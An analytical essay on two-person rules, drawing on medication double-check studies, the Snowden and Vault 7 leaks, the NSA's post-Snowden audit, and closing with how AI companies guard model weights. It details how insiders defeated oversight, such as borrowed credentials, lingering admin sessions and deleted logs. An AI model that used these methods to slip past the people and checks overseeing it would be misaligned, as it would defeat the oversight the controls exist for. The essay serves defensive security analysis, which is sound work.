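Checks were associated with fewer errors when they were optional. A second nurse was optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for one 26.3% of the time. The odds of an error when they asked were 0.71 times the odds when they didn't, a statistically significant difference (interval 0.54 to 0.95). Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check wants an answer, so the colleague pays attention. More careful nurses may also ask more often, and they would have made fewer errors anyway. An observational study can't separate the two explanations.

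The study also could not answer the most important question, how well independent checking works, because it included only 36 independent checks. It measured the double-checks that took place when a large hospital ordered them, and almost none of those were independent.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020), a review of earlier research by several of the same researchers, found 13 studies with usable numbers and rated three of them as good. One, from a Finnish hospital, linked double-checking to 56% lower odds of error. Another found no statistically clear effect, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

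The largest trial, from 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three Australian geriatric wards. Errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses when two nurses checked, so the second nurse prevented about one error per 1,160 doses. The trial counted only errors that appeared in charts or that staff reported, so it surely missed most errors.

The most useful study for understanding two-person rules is a simulation in which researchers planted errors and measured how often nurses caught them. The researchers randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to give a simulated patient either insulin, which required a double-check, or the sedative midazolam, which did not.

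| Planted error | Detected with a single check | Detected with a double-check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% |

Two nurses were clearly better at spotting the wrong drug, but two-thirds of the pairs still missed the wrong dose. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of double-checking. If each nurse had a 9% chance of catching the wrong dose and the two worked independently, a pair would catch it about 17% of the time (1 − 0.91²), but the pairs caught it 33% of the time. This is likely because the groups handled different drugs, and nurses learn to be wary of insulin. Within the double-check group, pairs who checked independently found both errors more often than pairs who primed each other, though there were too few pairs to be confident in this difference.

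Checks did even worse under pressure. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the two nurses checked the step that was wrong and missed the mistake. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, the typical participant performed only one of the double-check's seven items.

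The Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepted in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that good studies were scarce, but argued that hospitals should not abandon double-checks because of the review. It favors independent checks for selected high-risk drugs. This is a fair reading of the evidence, which counts heavily against routine primed checks but includes little about rare, independent ones.

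### Why the second person misses things

Each person in a two-person check may rely on the other. A nurse can be a little less careful because a second nurse will check the work, while the second assumes that a competent colleague got it right. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. At Minot, the convoy crew could assume that the breakout crew had looked, and the breakout crew knew that three more groups would look later. The published reviews do not establish what any of them was thinking.

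Differences in rank make a second person less likely to speak up. Junior nurses sometimes fail to correct a senior colleague, and Koyama and colleagues note that observers saw this happen in the insulin simulation. They doubt that any check on a real ward is fully independent, since the checker knows whose work it is and how good that person usually is. A two-person rule may therefore give much less protection when it pairs a new technician with a long-serving sergeant than when it pairs two equals.

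Repetition also dulls attention. A nurse who has confirmed a thousand correct doses expects the next one to be correct and confirms it out of habit. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip the procedure, lists low perceived risk among the main barriers, along with interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. Crews who believed they were towing missiles without warheads also saw little risk, which gave them a reason to hurry.

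Finally, the second person may not know what a wrong act looks like, as with the bomber crews who did not realize that "verify" meant a physical check. In the insulin simulation, pairs found it much easier to notice the wrong drug than the wrong dose, probably because reading a label is easier than repeating a calculation.

### From medicines to secrets

A second person would probably catch a careful thief less often than a nurse catches a wrong dose, so the hospital figures do not give a detection rate for spies or saboteurs. A nurse who makes a mistake is not hiding it, whereas a thief can choose the moment, distract the partner and prime the check on purpose. Nurses also encounter medication errors regularly, while most people who guard cipher keys or warheads will never see a betrayal, which makes it hard to stay alert for one.

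Other differences favor the two-person rule. Some wrong acts, such as taking out a camera next to an open safe, are far more obvious than a misplaced decimal point. The chance of being seen by a second person can also deter a thief, but it can't deter an honest mistake. The studies measure only attention, so they apply best to rules that depend on someone watching or approving, and hardly at all to a lock with two combinations, which does not depend on the partner's attention.

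The gap between compliance and independent checking probably does carry over. The Sydney hospital could have reported 93.5% compliance even though almost nobody did the independent checks that were supposed to make the policy work. Similarly, two signatures on every line of a register don't show that the second person checked independently.

### Can more guards make things worse?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could increase the danger they were meant to reduce, for three reasons. Common-mode errors defeat every layer at once, as the wrong paperwork did at Minot. Social shirking occurs when people leave the work to others. Overcompensation occurs when people take more risks because they feel better protected.

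Every new guard is also a possible insider. If one guard in 1,000 would help an attacker, a site with 10 guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one, and a site with 100 guards has about a 9.5% chance. Adding guards therefore makes a site less secure if a single guard can open the gate and the others are unlikely to notice.

A two-person rule differs from hiring more guards because it requires two people to act where one was enough before. Sagan's arithmetic about insiders applies to the number of people eligible to take part, not to the requirement for two of them. An organization that adds 50 names to the access list so that a second person is always available gains a check on each person but also gives a traitor more potential partners. Sagan's points about shirking and shared errors apply directly to the pair.

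Bunn replied to Sagan in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (*Risk Analysis*, 2004). There is a good case for more guards even if all three of Sagan's mechanisms are real. Two guards cannot hold off a dozen armed attackers, however attentive they are. A site can also limit the danger from insiders by not letting any guard open the vault alone. Sagan's argument is stronger when the extra people repeat a check that others have already made than when they add strength or do a different job.

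*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested the argument with a computer simulation that kept adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that extra guards could backfire under certain assumptions about how they behave, but finding out how often real people behave that way requires observations like those from the hospital wards.

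## Shared administrator access at the NSA and the CIA

A computer can only check accounts and passwords, so one person who knows two passwords can pass for two people, whereas anyone at a hospital bedside can see whether a second nurse is present. This matters most for system administrators, who need access that ordinary users don't have to install software, repair servers and move files. Edward Snowden at the National Security Agency and Joshua Schulte at the CIA both had such access, and both took far more than Walker could have photographed with a Minox camera.

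### Why administrators are hard to pair

An administrator can usually open any file on a machine, give an account new permissions, and edit the logs that record who did what. Any of these powers can defeat a two-person rule enforced by software on the same machine. For example, if the software requires a colleague's approval before anyone opens a secret file, an administrator can turn off the requirement. He can also create a second account, approve his own request from it, and delete the evidence.

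Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, in *Two-Person Control Administration*, trace discussion of the problem to a 1970s security study. Software that separates roles or detects intruders does not work against someone who can replace it. Their example is Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for the Soviet Union. As administrator of some of the FBI's counterintelligence computers, he could look up whether the bureau had found his drop sites or was investigating him.

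Shared passwords make things worse. If five administrators use one account, the log may show when the account copied a file, but not which of the five was using it. If a rule requires approval from two accounts and all five people know both passwords, any of them can satisfy it alone. The bankers' committee made the same complaint in 1904 about attendants who handled both keys to a box. People usually share passwords for innocent reasons, such as needing to fix a server while the colleague who runs it is on leave.

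### What Snowden could reach

Snowden moved to Hawaii in March 2012 to work for the contractor Dell as a systems administrator at an NSA center. His job included moving large numbers of files between internal servers. None of the methods he used to collect documents required advanced computer skills. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016), he first used two ordinary download programs that the NSA made available to administrators. He gave them lists of web addresses, some of which he generated with simple scripts. Later he used his administrator privileges to search colleagues' personal network drives and copy what he found.

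Snowden's copying set off no alarms, because large transfers were part of his work. But in 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive held far more than most employees' drives and asked him what he was doing. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties, and the committee reports no further action.

In late August 2012 Snowden asked for a different computer setup, in which a physical desktop machine ran a virtual one stored on a server. The committee says this opened a loophole for getting files out, but the details remain classified. Marcy Wheeler, a journalist who read the review page by page in emptywheel's *Working Thread*, thinks the loophole was a working disc drive or USB port that he could use without a partner.

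In March 2013 Snowden moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst, which gave him access to more documents. His new desk did not have the same setup, so to take files out he had to drive twenty minutes to his old building after hours. He had no reason to be there for his new job.

The committee concluded that a few simple measures, including a two-person rule for moving data onto removable media, would have greatly reduced what Snowden took or stopped him altogether. It is probably right about the amount, because a partner would have had to come along on every late visit and would have seen an analyst copying files onto a drive at a desk that was no longer his. While Snowden was still an administrator, a partner would have had less reason to suspect him. The colleague who asked about his full drive was already a kind of second person, and a routine explanation seems to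 have satisfied him. The NSA promised a two-person rule for administrators after the leaks, with mixed results.

Official accounts differ slightly on when the copying began. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported in 2016 that Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The House committee dates the first mass downloads to July 12, 2012. Both could be right if he spent July gathering files on his network drive and began removing them after he got the new setup. According to Wheeler, Snowden has said the July downloads were part of his job transferring documents.

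### The borrowed certificate

The best evidence about shared credentials is *Congressional Notification* (Bauman, 2014), a one-page memo that the NSA sent to the House Judiciary Committee on February 10, 2014. It reports that an NSA civilian employee let Snowden use his digital certificate, which identifies its holder to the network, to reach classified information, even though the employee knew that the NSA had denied Snowden this access. At Snowden's request, the employee also typed his password at Snowden's computer. Snowden captured the password without the employee's knowledge and could then reach even more classified information.

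While the employee sat at the keyboard, two cleared people were present, as a two-person rule would require. But the employee only provided access. He did not know that Snowden planned to disclose anything, and the memo does not suggest that he checked what Snowden opened. Once Snowden had the password, he could get access without the employee.

The employee admitted to FBI agents on June 18, 2013, that he had lent the certificate. This is probably true, since the admission cost him his clearance and his job. He did not know that the password had been captured, so he could not have been the source for that part of the story, and the memo has no explanation of how the NSA found out.

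Snowden had denied a broader accusation the month before. In November 2013, Reuters had reported, citing an unidentified source, that he might have persuaded 20 to 25 colleagues to give him their logins and passwords by saying he needed them for his work, according to ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014). In an online question-and-answer session, which DW's *Snowden live chat* covered, Snowden wrote that he had not stolen passwords or tricked "an army of co-workers."

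The memo contradicts the first half of that denial but not the second. It describes one colleague whose credentials Snowden used. It also says that a member of the military and a contractor were implicated and that the NSA removed their access in August 2013, but it doesn't say what they did. The House committee says that Snowden asked "several" co-workers for their credentials. So there is good evidence that one colleague was involved and weaker evidence that several were, but the only source for 20 or more is anonymous.

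### The House review and its critics

The House committee's account is second-hand. To avoid interfering with a possible trial, its staff did not interview Snowden or his colleagues, and spoke instead to officials who had read reports of interviews with them.

Barton Gellman, one of four journalists to whom Snowden gave documents, attacked the committee's summary in an article for The Century Foundation. The committee said that Snowden had never obtained a high-school equivalency diploma, but Gellman had seen the official test report and gives the diploma's number. The committee also wrote that Snowden had "shin splints," but Gellman says Army records show stress fractures in both legs. Gellman acknowledges that he is not neutral, but he cites records that the committee could have obtained.

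These errors concern Snowden's life story and have little bearing on how he got the files. For its account of the copying, the committee relied largely on the NSA's technical reconstructions, which are better evidence than an official's memory of somebody else's interview. The reconstructions also embarrass the NSA, so it had less reason to invent them.

The figure of 1.5 million documents is more doubtful. Snowden's lawyer, Ben Wizner, called it "nonsensical" in an interview with The Intercept (2016) and said the committee seemed to have counted what Snowden could have reached. Senior officials had also been cautious. Gellman quotes Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, as saying the agency could count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded." The total excludes 374,000 blank documents, which suggest that Snowden was copying in bulk without looking at each file.

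Snowden flew to Moscow in June 2013, so no court has tested any of this. Nobody has proved how many documents he took, or how many of them he opened with someone else's credentials. The second number matters more for two-person rules. If he got most of the files through his own access, a ban on sharing passwords would have changed little, and only a check on copying would have made much difference.

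### Vault 7

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. They came from DevLAN, a network on which the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence developed software. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (October 2017) concluded that an employee had stolen the data in the spring of 2016, almost three years after Snowden's first disclosures, and called the center's daily security practices "woefully lax."

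| What the task force found | What one person could therefore do |
|---|---|
| Users shared administrator-level passwords | Act through an account that others also used |
| Most of the sensitive cyber weapons were not in separate compartments | Reach many tools from one place |
| No effective controls on removable media | Carry copies away |
| No monitoring of user activity and no robust server audits | Do all this without anyone noticing |
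| Old data stayed available indefinitely | Take years of work at once |

The task force estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is wide because nobody had kept the records needed to narrow it, and the task force admitted to making "educated assumptions." It had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have one valuable folder, which held the finished versions of all the tools. That folder was better protected, and its size, several terabytes, made it harder to export. WikiLeaks had also published older tools when it could have published newer ones.

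The CIA did not notice the theft for about a year, until WikiLeaks announced it. As with Walker's photographs, copying the data left the originals in place. The task force wrote that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss."

DevLAN nevertheless met all of the agency's security requirements, because they left out the most important controls. The CIA monitored users on its main office network but did not require monitoring on "mission systems" such as DevLAN, which operational units ran themselves to gain speed and flexibility. Security reviews and training for privileged users also focused on the main network.

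### How Schulte kept his access

Joshua Schulte was a software engineer who worked on these tools. At his trial, prosecutors said that the CIA withdrew his administrator privileges in April 2016 after a dispute at work, but that he had already opened an administrator session on one of the servers. Withdrawing the privileges did not end that session. He later used it to restore his access, copied backup files and deleted logs to hide what he had done.

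Removing someone from a list of authorized people therefore does not end their access if they are still logged in. Similarly, a manager who wants to exclude one of five people from an account with a shared password has to change the password and tell the other four. Until then, the excluded person can still log in.

This evidence doesn't show that Schulte needed anyone else's password. The task force listed shared passwords among the network's general weaknesses, but in the prosecution's account he relied on privileges that had been his own. Password sharing more clearly caused harm afterwards, by making it harder for investigators to establish who had taken the files.

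His lawyers argued that security on the network was so poor that many other people could have done it. They could cite the CIA's own task force report, which became evidence in the case. CPO Magazine observed that a 2020 letter from Senator Ron Wyden, which quoted the report, strengthened the defense's argument. The argument had some force, because if ten people know a password, a log entry under that account leaves ten suspects. Prosecutors then need other evidence, such as door records or traces on a particular workstation, to identify who used the account.

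The first trial ended in March 2020. The jury deadlocked on the espionage charges but convicted Schulte of contempt of court and lying to the FBI, according to FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks*. The shared access may have contributed to the deadlock, but hung juries do not give reasons. At the second trial, Schulte represented himself and again denied being the source, Shadowproof reported. In July 2022, after nearly three days of deliberation, the jury convicted him on four counts of espionage, four of computer hacking and one of lying to FBI agents. Judge Jesse Furman later threw out an obstruction charge but upheld most of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023).

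Furman sentenced Schulte to 40 years in February 2024. More than six of those years were for possessing child sexual abuse images, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Furman said the full damage would probably never be known, but that he had "no doubt it was massive," as Fortune (2024) reported. The sentence is little evidence of whether logs deter leaks, since by the government's account Schulte had tried to delete them and the CIA did not notice.

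### What a rule for administrators needs

Each administrator needs a separate account that a colleague cannot borrow. Requiring a certificate and a password was not enough at the NSA, because an employee lent Snowden the certificate and typed the password on Snowden's machine. An approver should use only their own computer to approve a request, since the person asking has had no chance to record keystrokes there.

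When an organization withdraws someone's access, it also has to close their open sessions, change any password they knew, and look for accounts they created. Backups need the same protection as the originals, because requiring two people for access to the main server is of little use if one person can read last night's copy.

The people subject to the rule must not be able to tamper with the program that enforces it or with the logs. A common solution is to send the logs to a server that a different team runs. An administrator on that team could still delete them, but a thief would have to recruit one of those administrators or wait for a mistake, rather than delete the logs himself.

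Some older systems split the administrator's job instead. Potter and colleagues mention Multics, an early operating system from MIT, whose designers pioneered dividing the work into roles so that many tasks needed more than one person. This approach, called separation of duties, limits what each person can do, but nobody repeats anyone else's work, so a harmful change within one person's role can still get through.

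### Doing the work twice

In ISE-T, which compares two administrators' versions of the same job, each administrator types a command that opens a private copy of the server's file system. Their changes go into a separate layer on top of the original files, with markers for deletions, so the real server stays as it was. When both have finished, the software checks that the two layers change the same files and give them the same contents, owners and permissions. If anything differs, ISE-T applies neither version and shows both administrators the differences so they can make corrections and try again.

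Potter and colleagues tested a prototype on nine experienced computer users, who each carried out eleven tasks. Ten were ordinary jobs such as installing a program or changing the machine's name, and the researchers list eight of them as producing equivalent results. One of the two failures was unavoidable, because installing a remote-login service creates a new random key each time. In the other, users edited a configuration file in different ways, and some added a comment.

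Even the eight successes included some disagreement, because one user scheduled a daily job by a different method from the rest. If the researchers had picked two of the nine at random, that user would have been in the pair 2/9, or 22%, of the time, and ISE-T would have rejected an honest change. This would happen less often in an office with standard procedures, but each false alarm takes up two people's time and leads them to expect that a mismatch is harmless.

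The eleventh task was to plant a back door, a program that would give whoever ran it full administrator powers. ISE-T caught every back door. This test was harder than the usual threat, in which one administrator is dishonest and the other is honest and plants nothing.

ISE-T can also fail without collusion. When the two administrators' work doesn't match, they are supposed to talk and settle their differences. A dishonest one can say, "You forgot this file," and a trusting partner may add it. ISE-T then depends on the partner's judgment. The partner is still better placed than most approvers, because they have just done the whole job themselves and have a list of the differences.

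Simple approval, in which the second administrator only looks at a finished change, resembles the primed checks in the Sydney hospital. If an upgrade replaces thousands of files, the approver is unlikely to spot one that should not be there, whereas ISE-T finds it as easily among thousands as among ten. But a one-hour job takes two hours of staff time under ISE-T, and perhaps an hour and five minutes with an approver. Potter and colleagues concede that their system is too expensive for many commercial sites.

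The paper also describes two modes that take less staff time. In one, meant mainly for training, a senior administrator approves a junior's work without repeating it. In the other, a single administrator's changes take effect immediately, and the system saves a record of them for an auditor, linked to the request they were meant to fulfil. The second mode suits emergencies, when only one person is available and a colleague can review the work later, but it also gives a dishonest administrator time to use a back door before anyone finds it.

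ISE-T would have helped much less against theft, because it compares changes, and copying a file changes nothing on the server. An administrator working in a private copy can still read the files in it, so the system would have done almost nothing to stop Snowden's downloads. It might have obstructed Schulte when he restored his privileges and deleted logs, if it had covered those servers and his old session could not have bypassed it.

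Having a second administrator repeat the work does not help with copying, because two requests for the same file show only that both people asked for it. The second person has to judge whether the first has a good reason to take the file, and the system has to block any export without that approval. The federal guidance on dual authorization, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, lets each organization choose which commands and actions need two people. An agency could require two approvals for creating an account, but not for bulk copying, and still comply.

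## How the NSA's two-person reform fared under audit

After Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, introduced a two-person rule at the agency. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) describes the general idea as preventing anyone from reaching sensitive information without a colleague's approval. The version that auditors later examined was narrower, requiring two authorized people for access to data centers and machine rooms, where the agency keeps its servers.

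The rule was one of 40 measures in Secure-the-Net, a program meant to tighten controls on computers and data and increase oversight of staff. The director wanted all 40 finished by June 2015. That month the NSA told the House and Senate intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

Congress asked the Department of Defense Inspector General to find out whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses Snowden exploited and completed every measure. The audit ran from January to July 2016, and the inspector general issued a secret report on August 29. The public got a redacted version in June 2017, after The New York Times requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

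### What the auditors checked

The auditors examined seven of the 40 measures, all about privileged access, because they judged these riskier. They visited four sites: the Washington headquarters, NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University. They did not choose the sites by statistical sampling, so their results don't give a failure rate for the whole agency. The results are also weak evidence about the other 33 measures, because the auditors picked the seven for their risk.

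The auditors read policies and logs, interviewed data-center managers and privileged users, and tried to get into server racks, the cabinets that hold the machines. They also tested whether the login controls kept people out of systems they weren't approved to use.

| Measure | Result | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Design a new model for system administration | Effective | The model matched administrators' powers to their tasks |
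| Count the system administrators | Effective | The NSA sorted them into three tiers and removed privileges some did not need |
| Two-person access to data centers | Partial | There was no guidance on keys, and some racks were unlocked |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partial | It did not cover all high-risk users |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective | It did not cover everyone with privileged access |
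| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective | The number rose |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not effective | The number rose |

Data transfer agents are people authorized to move files on removable media such as USB drives. Two-stage authentication requires an administrator to prove their identity in two ways. This makes a stolen password less useful, but it involves only one person.

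Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found* (2017) overstated the NSA's progress by reporting that it had implemented four of the seven steps. Two of those four, including the two-person rule, were only partly in place.

### Unlocked racks behind controlled doors

The two-person rule worked best at controlling entry to the data centers. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the sites followed consistent processes for authorizing people to enter. But at three of the four sites, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, the auditors saw unlocked server racks and other unsecured sensitive equipment. They also found that the NSA did not sufficiently oversee people and equipment inside the data centers.

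The unlocked racks matter because two people who enter a room together may not stay together. If one works at the far end of a row, the other may be alone with an unlocked rack and could remove a drive or plug in a device. Locking the rack prevents this only if that person can't easily get the key. The Navy has detailed rules on who may know each combination to a safe that holds cipher keys, but the NSA had no guidance on managing the keys to its racks.

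The auditors did not report that anyone took anything from a rack, and redactions hide how many racks were open. The problem may not have been new to the agency. The auditors cite an audit of server security, completed by the NSA's own inspector general in June 2015, in their discussion of the racks.

Even a perfect version of this rule would have done little to stop Snowden, who worked from an ordinary desk. The House committee thought a two-person rule for removable media would have hindered him. One of the other Secure-the-Net measures may have included that rule, but the public version of the audit redacts most of the descriptions of the other measures.

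### How unfinished measures came to count as complete

The NSA could not say how many privileged users it had before the reform. It had listed them by hand in a spreadsheet that it no longer had when the auditors asked for it. The agency's deputy chief information officer told the auditors that after the leaks the NSA had "arbitrarily" removed privileged access from a group of users, who could apply by email to get it back. Other privileged users kept their access without reapplying.

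The NSA recorded the reduction as complete in July 2013. But the users who had lost their access were applying to get it back from July to September, so the agency could not yet know how many would return. Once it began enrolling users through a formal process, their number rose steadily and was still rising in May 2016. The auditors said the agency should have treated its new count as the starting point for a reduction, but it reported the count as the reduction itself.

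The same thing happened with data transfer agents. The NSA had kept that list by hand too, and the file became corrupted in the months before the leaks. Officials estimated how many agents there had been but admitted they could not support the estimate. In January 2014 the agency canceled everyone's authorization and made them reapply. By March it had received fewer requests than its estimate, so it declared the measure complete. The number of approved agents then rose for the next twelve months.

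The real figures are secret, but a hypothetical example shows the problem. Suppose an agency guesses that 1,000 people are allowed to use removable media, asks everyone to reapply, gets 800 requests, and reports a reduction of 200. If only 700 people were allowed before and the agency approves every request, the number has risen by 100. If the total reaches 950 a year later, the reduction still counts as complete, because nobody has set a limit.

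The deputy chief information officer said the aim had been to overhaul how the agency vetted data transfer agents, not to have fewer of them. This was worthwhile, because a two-person rule needs a reliable list of who is authorized, and the agency said it now had one for the first time in years. But the measure was called a reduction, and Congress would have had no reason to think it meant something else.

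The NSA also lacked a written standard for when a measure was finished. Staff decided what each measure required in working groups and informal discussions that they did not document. Officials told the auditors that they sometimes wrote the internal completion report after reporting the measure as complete. The agency did not formally assess the risks until April 2016, when much of the work was already done.

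The auditors give completion dates for four of the NSA's seven measures and judge only two of those four effective. They describe two-person access as "ongoing," so the NSA had probably not claimed that it was finished.

Motherboard (2017) suggested more sinister explanations for the missing lists. The NSA might have been hiding how many people had Snowden's kind of access, or a foreign adversary might have destroyed the lists to protect other insiders. The public part of the audit contains no evidence of either. Poor record-keeping seems more likely, since the agency kept both lists by hand and had no strategy for the reform. Oddly, though, the auditors did not explain how two such important lists went missing at about the same time.

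### The NSA's reply

The NSA thought the auditors had underrated its progress. Its chief information officer, Gregory Smithberger, called the work "a good news story" because the agency had done so much in a short time while continuing its intelligence work. He also said that it had been rebuilding its systems to share more information with other agencies, and that there were "no silver bullets" in network security.

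The NSA objected to the auditors' sentence saying that it had cared more about acting than about assessing specific risks. It asked for wording that reflected the urgency after the leaks, and described its approach as "tactical and reactionary." The auditors agreed with that description but kept the sentence, because they thought the agency should still have had a strategy and a way to measure whether the changes worked.

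The NSA's argument is strongest for the summer of 2013. When an agency has just lost a huge number of secrets and doesn't know who else could take more, it is sensible to cancel people's access first and do the paperwork later. But by March 2014, when the NSA declared the reduction in data transfer agents complete, it had had nine months to decide what counted as a reduction. The June 2015 report to Congress came more than a year after that.

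The NSA and the auditors were closer on what the reform had achieved. Both said nobody could eliminate insider risk, and the auditors accepted that the agency had reduced some of it. The NSA agreed with every recommendation. The auditors were satisfied with its answer on keys, but asked for more detail on how it would extend two-stage authentication and monitoring to all administrators and make approvals consistent.

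When the audit became public, the agency told FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) that it had "never stopped seeking and implementing ways" to strengthen its security policies and controls.

### Still unfinished after nine years

The NSA's inspector general, who is separate from the Defense Department's, found that the agency had not properly implemented two-person access controls in its data centers and equipment rooms. The finding appeared in the inspector general's first unclassified semiannual report, published in 2018. Nextgov noted that it was on a list of high-priority recommendations that were all at least six months old. The NSA then had 699 open recommendations in total, and 76% were overdue.

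The finding appeared again in July 2019, according to Defense One's *The NSA Is Behind Schedule on Surveillance-Abuse Controls*. The NSA Office of the Inspector General repeated it in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* for the six months to September 2021, and again in March 2022. The latest public report that appears to mention the control, which the office published in February 2023, covers the six months to September 30, 2022, more than nine years after Snowden's disclosures.

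These reports use almost the same sentence each time and don't give the number of sites that failed. A single unresolved recommendation could have kept the finding on the list, so its repetition is weak evidence of how widespread the problem was. But inspections did keep finding related problems. In 2022 the NSA Office of the Inspector General reported unsecured equipment racks at the NSA's office serving the military commands that defend North America, where staff were unofficially managing the equipment rooms. It also found a lack of data-center security at the office serving U.S. Special Operations Command. Both inspections were virtual, so inspectors learned of these problems without walking through the rooms. An inspection of NSA Utah, one of the sites in the 2016 audit, led to 127 new recommendations, but it is unclear from the public summary whether the racks there were locked.

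Understaffing may be part of the explanation. In 2021 the NSA Office of the Inspector General examined software that chooses which collection sites should look for a target's communications. The NSA had too few people to carry out two-person checks of this system consistently, which increased the risk of sending targets to sites not allowed to collect on them. Those checks guard against mistakes rather than theft, but a two-person rule in a data center also requires a second qualified person whenever someone works there.

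The next semiannual report, for the six months to March 2023, does not mention the two-person control. This does not mean the NSA had fixed it, because its Office of the Inspector General had stopped describing the main outstanding findings and now listed old recommendations only by date and number. One open recommendation comes from a report dated June 19, 2015, the same date as the server security audit that the Defense Department's auditors had cited. It is probably the same audit, so part of it would have remained unresolved after almost eight years. The list does not give the recommendation's subject, however, so it may have nothing to do with server racks.

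The same report describes a senior executive who gave an assistant the passwords to the executive's profile on a classified system. The assistant used the profile for administrative work, and there is no suggestion of spying, but this was the same kind of sharing that had let Snowden use a colleague's access.

There are also signs of improvement. Open recommendations fell from 764 in September 2021 to 561 a year later, and the NSA Office of the Inspector General counted 304 in September 2023. By then it rated the NSA's management of identities and access at level 3 of 5, meaning the agency applied its policies consistently. Only levels 4 and 5 count as effective. However, a review of 11 inspections from 2021 and 2022 found that failure to follow existing policies was still among the most common problems.

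### Would the rule have applied to later losses?

NSA employees and contractors kept taking classified material during the reform. Harold Martin, a contractor at Booz Allen Hamilton, took paper files and terabytes of data over about two decades, until the FBI arrested him in August 2016, the month the auditors issued their report. He pleaded guilty in 2019. Nghia Pho, an NSA software developer, admitted taking material home between 2010 and 2015.

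A two-person rule at data center doors would not have covered the paper Martin carried out of an office or the files either man copied at his desk. A rule for removable media could have covered the digital files, but the men took much of the material before the NSA began its reform. Motherboard asked whether Martin had been on the lists of privileged users and data transfer agents, or had copied data without authorization. Because the old lists were lost, this is harder to answer for the years before 2013.

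Reality Winner, a contract translator at an NSA site in Georgia, printed a secret report in 2017 and mailed it to a news organization. She was probably not a privileged user, and she needed neither a server room nor a USB drive. To stop her, a second person would have had to approve the printing or check what she carried out of the building. In 2016, while she was an Air Force translator, she had put a removable storage device into a Top Secret computer. The government said it did not know whether she had copied anything. A two-person rule for removable media would have covered her use of the device, if the rule applied to the Air Force's computer.

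In 2022 Jareh Dalke, who worked at the NSA for less than a month, tried to sell classified documents to an FBI employee he believed was a Russian agent. That summer the inspector general still listed the two-person control for data centers as unfinished, but finishing it would probably have made no difference, because he could get the documents through his ordinary job.

The two-person rule's effect is hardest to judge in the most damaging case, the loss of NSA hacking tools. In August 2016 a person or group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had the tools, and later released many of them. Attackers used some in WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017. Government Executive reported that the breach had been traced to Russian sources, while FCW wrote that it was unclear whether an insider had supplied the tools. If hackers took them from a computer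 outside the NSA's buildings, a rule about who may enter a data center would not have applied. The rule might have helped if an insider copied them from a server in a data center, provided that the second person stayed close enough to see.

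## Two-person rules at AI companies

A thief can copy model weights, like Walker's key cards, and leave the originals in place. The thief can then run the model without the filters and monitoring that its developer puts around it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that a second person must approve access to their weights, but their public descriptions of the rule are short compared with the Navy's manual on cipher keys.

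### RAND's security levels

Companies usually describe the security of their model weights using the scale in the RAND Corporation report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024). Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
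| 4 | Leading state cyber agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

RAND advised AI companies to keep all copies of their model weights on a few closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people who can access the weights.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of companies' internal models, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. That rating is generous, at least for Anthropic, because the company's security standard does not cover theft by the employees best placed to steal its weights.

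### Anthropic's second approver

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a two-person rule early on, in *Frontier Model Security*. Nobody would have standing access to the systems that train, store or run a leading model. An employee who needed access would give a coworker a business reason, and the coworker could grant access for a limited time. Anthropic argued that even young companies without large budgets could do this.

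In October 2024 Anthropic published a more detailed plan, which is still in its online history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The employee would also have to use a hardware security device and would get only the permissions the task required. Researchers would work with tools that did not expose the weights directly. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights, which might help it catch anyone looking for the real ones.

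By February 2026, Anthropic required a second employee to approve access to weights and other sensitive resources, according to its risk report that month. This is two-party authorization, which is weaker than the Navy's two-person integrity because the approver doesn't have to stay and watch what the other person does. Anthropic redacted part of its description, so the full rule may be stricter.

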